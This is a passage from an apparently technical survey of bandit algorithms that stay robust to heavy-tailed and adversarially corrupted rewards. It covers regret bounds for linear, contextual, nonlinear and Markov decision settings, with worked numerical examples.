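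32 log T/Δ + 4C.

With Δ = 0.1, a million rounds and C = 1,000, this is about 4,400 plus 4,000.

Jun and colleagues showed in 2018 that, without the extra width, corruption of only order log T can cause linear regret for the UCB rule. The adversary lowers the rewards of every arm except one poor arm that it wants the learner to choose. Since the learner rarely plays arms that look bad, the adversary needs to change only a few rewards.

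Lykouris and colleagues' algorithm does not need to know C, and its regret grows linearly with C. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, no algorithm that is optimal on clean data can have regret that grows more slowly with C. Gupta, Koren and Talwar improved on Lykouris and colleagues' regret bound in 2019.

If a constant share ε of the rewards is false, C can be as large as εT, so a regret bound linear in C is also linear in T. At ε = 0.01 and a million rounds, the term 4C is 40,000, while always playing an arm with gap 0.1 gives a regret of 100,000. The effective gap gives a better guarantee. When all observed rewards lie between 0 and 1, false ones can move an average by at most ε, so an arm with gap 0.1 still has an effective gap of at least 0.08 and causes only logarithmic regret. The median becomes necessary when false rewards are unbounded or the range of possible rewards is very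 wide.

Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, study a learner who must also respect constraints, such as a spending limit. The losses may change arbitrarily, and the budget C measures only how far the constraints drift from fixed values. If the learner sees the losses and constraint values of all arms after each round, its regret over T rounds is of order √T + C, up to logarithmic factors. If it sees the constraint values of only the chosen arm, the guarantee weakens to √T + C√T. For a million rounds and C = 10, these expressions are about 1,000 and 11,000.

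## Options described by features: linear and contextual choice

The bandit methods above estimate each arm separately. With 1,000 advertisements and 10,000 rounds, Robust UCB with Catoni's estimator would need about 111 plays of each advertisement to compute its indices, or about 111,000 plays in total. But a learner usually knows something about its options, such as an advertisement's subject, length and price. In a linear bandit, each option has a known feature vector x of d numbers, and its mean reward is x·θ, the sum of its features weighted by d unknown coefficients θ that all options share. The observed reward is x·θ plus noise with mean 0 and a moment of order 1 + r of at most v. In the contextual version, the available options change from round to round, for example because the features also describe the current visitor.

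### One estimate for all options

With light-tailed noise, the learner estimates θ by least squares. It keeps the matrix V, the sum of xxᵀ over all plays plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, and computes θ̂ = V^(−1) Σ y_s x_s from the rewards y_s. The uncertainty of an option is

h(x) = √(xᵀV^(−1)x),

and the learner plays the option with the largest x·θ̂ + βh(x), where the confidence radius β plays the role of the interval's width.

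For example, after 100 plays each of the options (1, 0) and (0, 1), both have an uncertainty of about 0.10. The option (1, 1) has an uncertainty of about 0.14, although the learner has never played it. But errors spread in the same way. One extreme reward of 1,000 from option (1, 0) raises the first coefficient by 10, which raises the estimate of every option whose first feature is positive.

Median-of-means does not apply directly here because it compares averages of blocks with the same mean, whereas rewards from different options have different means. Running a separate regression on each block of rounds does not help either, because later blocks contain mostly plays of the options that look best, which leaves the other directions of θ almost undetermined.

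### Repeated plays and truncation

Medina and Yang (2016) played each chosen option many times, took the median-of-means of its rewards, and ran one regression on the results. With finite variance, the regret grows as T^(3/4), because the learner uses up √T rounds on each choice. Shao, Yu and colleagues, in *Almost Optimal Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs* (2018), reversed the order of the steps in an algorithm called MENU:

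1. Play the chosen option k = 24 log(eT/δ) times, rounded up.
2. Run k regressions, where the j-th uses only the j-th reward from each choice. All of them have the same features, and therefore the same V.
3. Compute each regression's median distance from the others, and keep the one for which it is smallest.

Each regression lies within β/3 of θ with probability at least 3/4, so with high probability more than half of them do. Any two of these are at most 2β/3 apart, so the selected regression's median distance to the others is at most 2β/3. It therefore lies within 2β/3 of at least one regression that is within β/3 of θ, which puts it within β of θ.

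MENU's regret is of order T^(1/(1+r)), up to logarithms, which is √T for finite variance. The explicit bound is weak. With ten features, noise variance 1, δ = 0.05, and features and coefficients of length at most 1, it falls below the trivial limit of 2 on regret per round only after about 200 million rounds. The learner must also be able to repeat the same choice many times in a row (428 times for a million rounds), which is unrealistic if each visitor is different.

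Shao and colleagues' other algorithm, TOFU, plays each choice once and truncates. The least-squares estimate is a weighted sum of rewards in each of d directions, and TOFU drops any term that is too large. The weights change every round, so the learner has to store all rewards and truncate them again each time. Like the truncated mean, TOFU needs a bound on the raw moment, so its confidence width does not shrink to 0 when the rewards have no noise.

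### Huber regression

Huber regression limits the influence of each reward without repeated plays. It replaces the square of the scaled residual z = (y − x·θ)/σ with

z²/2 if |z| ≤ τ, and τ|z| − τ²/2 otherwise.

As in HuberUCB, a reward's influence on the estimate stops growing beyond the threshold τ. Each reward enters the estimate with its own feature vector, so the learner does not need to group rewards into blocks. Huang and colleagues used this approach for linear bandits with infinite variance, but their estimate has no closed formula, so the learner has to store all the data and go through them repeatedly in every round.

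*Heavy-Tailed Linear Bandits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that uses each reward only once, so the work per round no longer grows with the number of past rounds. After each play, the algorithm moves θ̂ one step against the gradient of the newest reward's loss, scaled by V^(−1), and then projects the result onto the set of permitted coefficients.

The threshold τ is low when the option's uncertainty is high, because a reward from a little-explored direction moves the estimate most. If the variance is finite, this choice of τ ensures that a single reward, however extreme, changes the predicted reward of any option x by at most a fixed multiple of h(x). For r < 1, the multiple grows slowly with t.

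The regret is of order dT^(1/(1+r)), up to logarithms. If the learner knows the noise variance σ_t² in each round, the bound for finite variance improves to order d√(Σσ_t²). For instance, if the variance is 1 in a tenth of the rounds and 0.01 in the rest, this bound is about a third of what it would be if the variance were 1 in every round.

These are rates, and the proven intervals are far too wide to use directly. With ten features, variance 1 and a million rounds, the confidence radius is about 14,800. Even for an option played in every round, the interval extends about 30 to each side of the estimate, although mean rewards lie between −1 and 1.

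*Nonlinear Bandit* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the one-pass method to mean rewards of the form μ(x·θ), where μ is a known increasing curve. A common choice is the logistic curve, which turns x·θ into a click probability. Earlier regret bounds for heavy-tailed rewards grew with 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the curve. The logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so if x·θ ranges from −5 to 5, 1/κ is about 150. The new bound replaces 1/κ with a factor of 6.

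### How regret grows with the number of features

Wang and colleagues call the rate dT^(1/(1+r)) optimal because it matches a lower bound by Shao and colleagues. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, point out that this lower bound uses rewards whose moment grows in proportion to d. With a moment bound that does not depend on d, the same construction gives a lower bound of only d^(r/(1+r)) T^(1/(1+r)), the rate for d separate arms.

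A construction with rare payouts gives a stronger lower bound on regret, d^(2r/(1+r)) T^(1/(1+r)). Suppose each option consists of ten choices between two alternatives, one of which is slightly better in each pair. For r = 0.5 and a million rounds, the best option pays 464 with probability 1 in 10,000, so it pays about 100 times. One wrong choice lowers the expected number of payouts to 95, while chance alone changes the number by about 10.

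Tajdini and colleagues also improve the upper bound, with an algorithm that can use ordinary robust mean estimators again. In each phase, the learner draws options at random from a fixed distribution. Let A be the average of xxᵀ under this distribution. For any option a, the quantity (a·A^(−1)x_s) y_s then has mean a·θ, apart from a small regularisation bias, because the random choice of x_s averages out the differences between options. Each phase therefore gives independent observations with the same mean, which the learner can combine with a truncated mean, median-of-means or Catoni's estimator. The learner chooses the distribution that minimises the largest moment of these quantities, and drops options that are clearly worse.

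The next table gives the exponents of T and d in the worst-case regret, without logarithms.

| Tail exponent r | Exponent of T | Exponent of d, earlier upper bound | Exponent of d, new upper bound | Exponent of d, new lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The exponent of T is known, and so is the exponent of d when the variance is finite. For r = 0.5 and 100 features, the new upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 2.2, ignoring constants and logarithms. Tajdini and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound is the true rate.

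When the set has only n options, *Nearly Optimal Regret for Stochastic Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Payoffs* reduced the dependence on d to √d. Its 2020 preprint left open the gap between √d and a lower bound of order d^(r/(1+r)). Tajdini and colleagues later added a factor of about (log n)^(r/(1+r)) to the lower bound, and their upper bound has the same factor. When r < 1, the two bounds still differ in d, with √d in the upper bound and d^(r/(1+r)) in the lower.

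The new algorithm needs a fixed set of options and long runs. For a horizon of a million rounds, with 1,000 options, ten features and variance 1, its first phase alone would take more than a million rounds.

### Catoni's estimator for general reward functions

Mean rewards may depend nonlinearly on the features. *Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that the true reward function belongs to a known class. Standard regret bounds for this problem grow in proportion to the range R of the rewards, even if large rewards are rare.

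Their method compares candidate functions in pairs. For two functions f and g, the difference between their squared errors on a reward y is

(f(x) − g(x))² + 2(f(x) − g(x))(g(x) − y).

Only the last term contains the noisy reward, so the learner averages this term with Catoni's estimator. For each function, it finds the largest estimated excess error relative to any other function, then selects the function for which this value is smallest. The confidence set consists of all functions close to the selected one on the options played so far, and the learner plays the option with the highest value under any function in the set.

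The leading term of the regret is proportional to √(Σσ_t²), multiplied by measures of the size of the function class and by a limit on the mean rewards. Here σ_t² is the variance of the option played in round t. The range R enters only through logarithms, so for the rare-payout option the regret depends mainly on the standard deviation of about 32 rather than the payout of 1,000. Ye and colleagues also prove that regret of order √(Σσ_t²) is unavoidable. A learner may have to play a noisy option many times to rule it out, even if the best option has no noise.

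If the variances are unknown, a second algorithm still gives a variance-based bound, but it also depends on the fourth moment of the rewards. The selection step is also hard to compute, because it minimises, over functions, a maximum that is itself taken over functions. Ye and colleagues give an alternative that picks at random from a set of acceptable candidates and has the same regret bound.

### Heavy tails and corrupted rewards together

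*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) extends the one-pass Huber method to handle an adversary who can change each reward after seeing it and the chosen option, within a total corruption budget C. The algorithm raises the scale σ of a residual when C is large and the option's uncertainty is high, so that the rewards that could distort the estimate most have less influence on it.

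For a common moment bound, the regret is of order

dT^(1/(1+r)) + dT^((1−r)/(2(1+r))) × max(1, C),

up to logarithms. Corruption of up to √T does not change the order. Heavier tails make each unit of corruption more costly: at a million rounds, the factor that multiplies dC is 1 for r = 1 and 10 for r = 0.5. Since C measures total size, a single false reward of 10,000 already uses a budget of 10,000.

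Tani and Futami state that the algorithm does not need to know C or the moment bound, but in their theorems for this case the learner uses valid upper limits on both. The limit on C replaces C in the regret bound, so a limit of 0.1T on C gives a bound linear in T even if no reward is false.

They compared their algorithm with an earlier one by Yu and colleagues, whose guarantee requires finite variance, over 5,000 rounds with ten features and a corruption level C of 0 or 100. With Student's t noise (3 degrees of freedom), the two had similar regret, but the new algorithm ran several orders of magnitude faster. With infinite-variance Pareto noise, the earlier algorithm's regret grew almost linearly even without corruption, while the new algorithm's regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds.

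### Noise without a mean

Noise can be so heavy-tailed that it has no mean. With Cauchy noise, the average of any number of observations has the same distribution as a single one, so the block averages in median-of-means are no more accurate than individual rewards. *Breaking the Moments Condition Barrier* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a mean of medians, which takes the median of each block and averages these medians. This estimates the centre of the distribution, so the noise has to be symmetric.

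If the noise exceeds y in absolute value with probability at most y^(−α), for some α > 0, then each observation lies more than 4^(1/α) from the centre with probability at most 1/4. By the same argument as for median-of-means, the median of a block of m observations lies that far away with probability at most 2e^(−m/8). The block medians therefore behave like bounded quantities, and averaging them reduces the error at the usual rate.

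The estimator can preprocess rewards for any linear bandit algorithm. Whenever the algorithm chooses an option, the learner plays it n times and passes on the mean of medians as a single reward. Since n grows only with powers of log T, the regret is of order d√T up to logarithms, even when the noise has no mean. This is consistent with the lower bound T^(1/(1+r)), whose hard cases have asymmetric rewards with rare payouts. For an option with rare payouts, nearly every block median is 0, and so is the estimate. Zhong and colleagues suggest that noise with mean 0 is enough when α > 1, but their proof relies on the noise being symmetric.

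The theorem requires each choice to be repeated many times. For Cauchy-like noise with α = 1, δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, it requires about 78,000 plays per choice, which allows only 12 different choices. In simulations with 20 options, the method had clearly lower regret than six earlier algorithms on Student's t noise with 1.02, 1 and 0.5 degrees of freedom. But these simulations lasted 10,000 rounds, and for that many rounds the theorem's formula gives more than 25,000 plays for a single choice, so they do not test the guarantee.

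### When choices change the state

In a Markov decision process, the learner's action affects both its reward and the state in which it makes the next choice. The learner usually cannot repeat an option k times, because the state changes after the first try. Wang and colleagues argue that one-pass Huber regression suits this setting because it needs only one reward per choice, though they do not prove a regret bound for it.

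Q-learning updates its estimate for an action by adding the observed reward to the discounted estimated value of the next state, so a false reward can spread from one state to others. The robust version by Maity and Mitra updates after every step. Its bound on the remaining bias grows when some state-action pair is rarely visited, but their lower bound, of order √ε, does not. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* closes this gap by collecting data over long periods and updating once at the end of each, so the number of updates grows only like log T.

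The batched algorithm also allows for false records of the next state. The values of states lie within known limits, so clipping them to these limits leaves a bias of order ε instead of √ε. For rewards, the algorithm uses a trimmed mean whose lower cut-off is below its upper cut-off only if ε is below 1/24. Even with no false rewards, the algorithm needs about 4,800 rewards per state-action pair in each batch when δ = 10^(−6), so it suits small problems with plenty of data.

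*Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* considers losses that either come from fixed distributions or change arbitrarily over time, and the learner does not know which. Its two algorithms skip losses above a threshold and subtract a bonus to compensate for the omitted part. If the learner knows how actions change the state, the regret over T episodes is of order T^(1/(1+r)) for changing losses and log T for fixed distributions. If it must also learn this, the bound for fixed distributions becomes log² T, and the proof also requires the loss version of truncated non-positivity. Both algorithms need r and the moment bound in advance.
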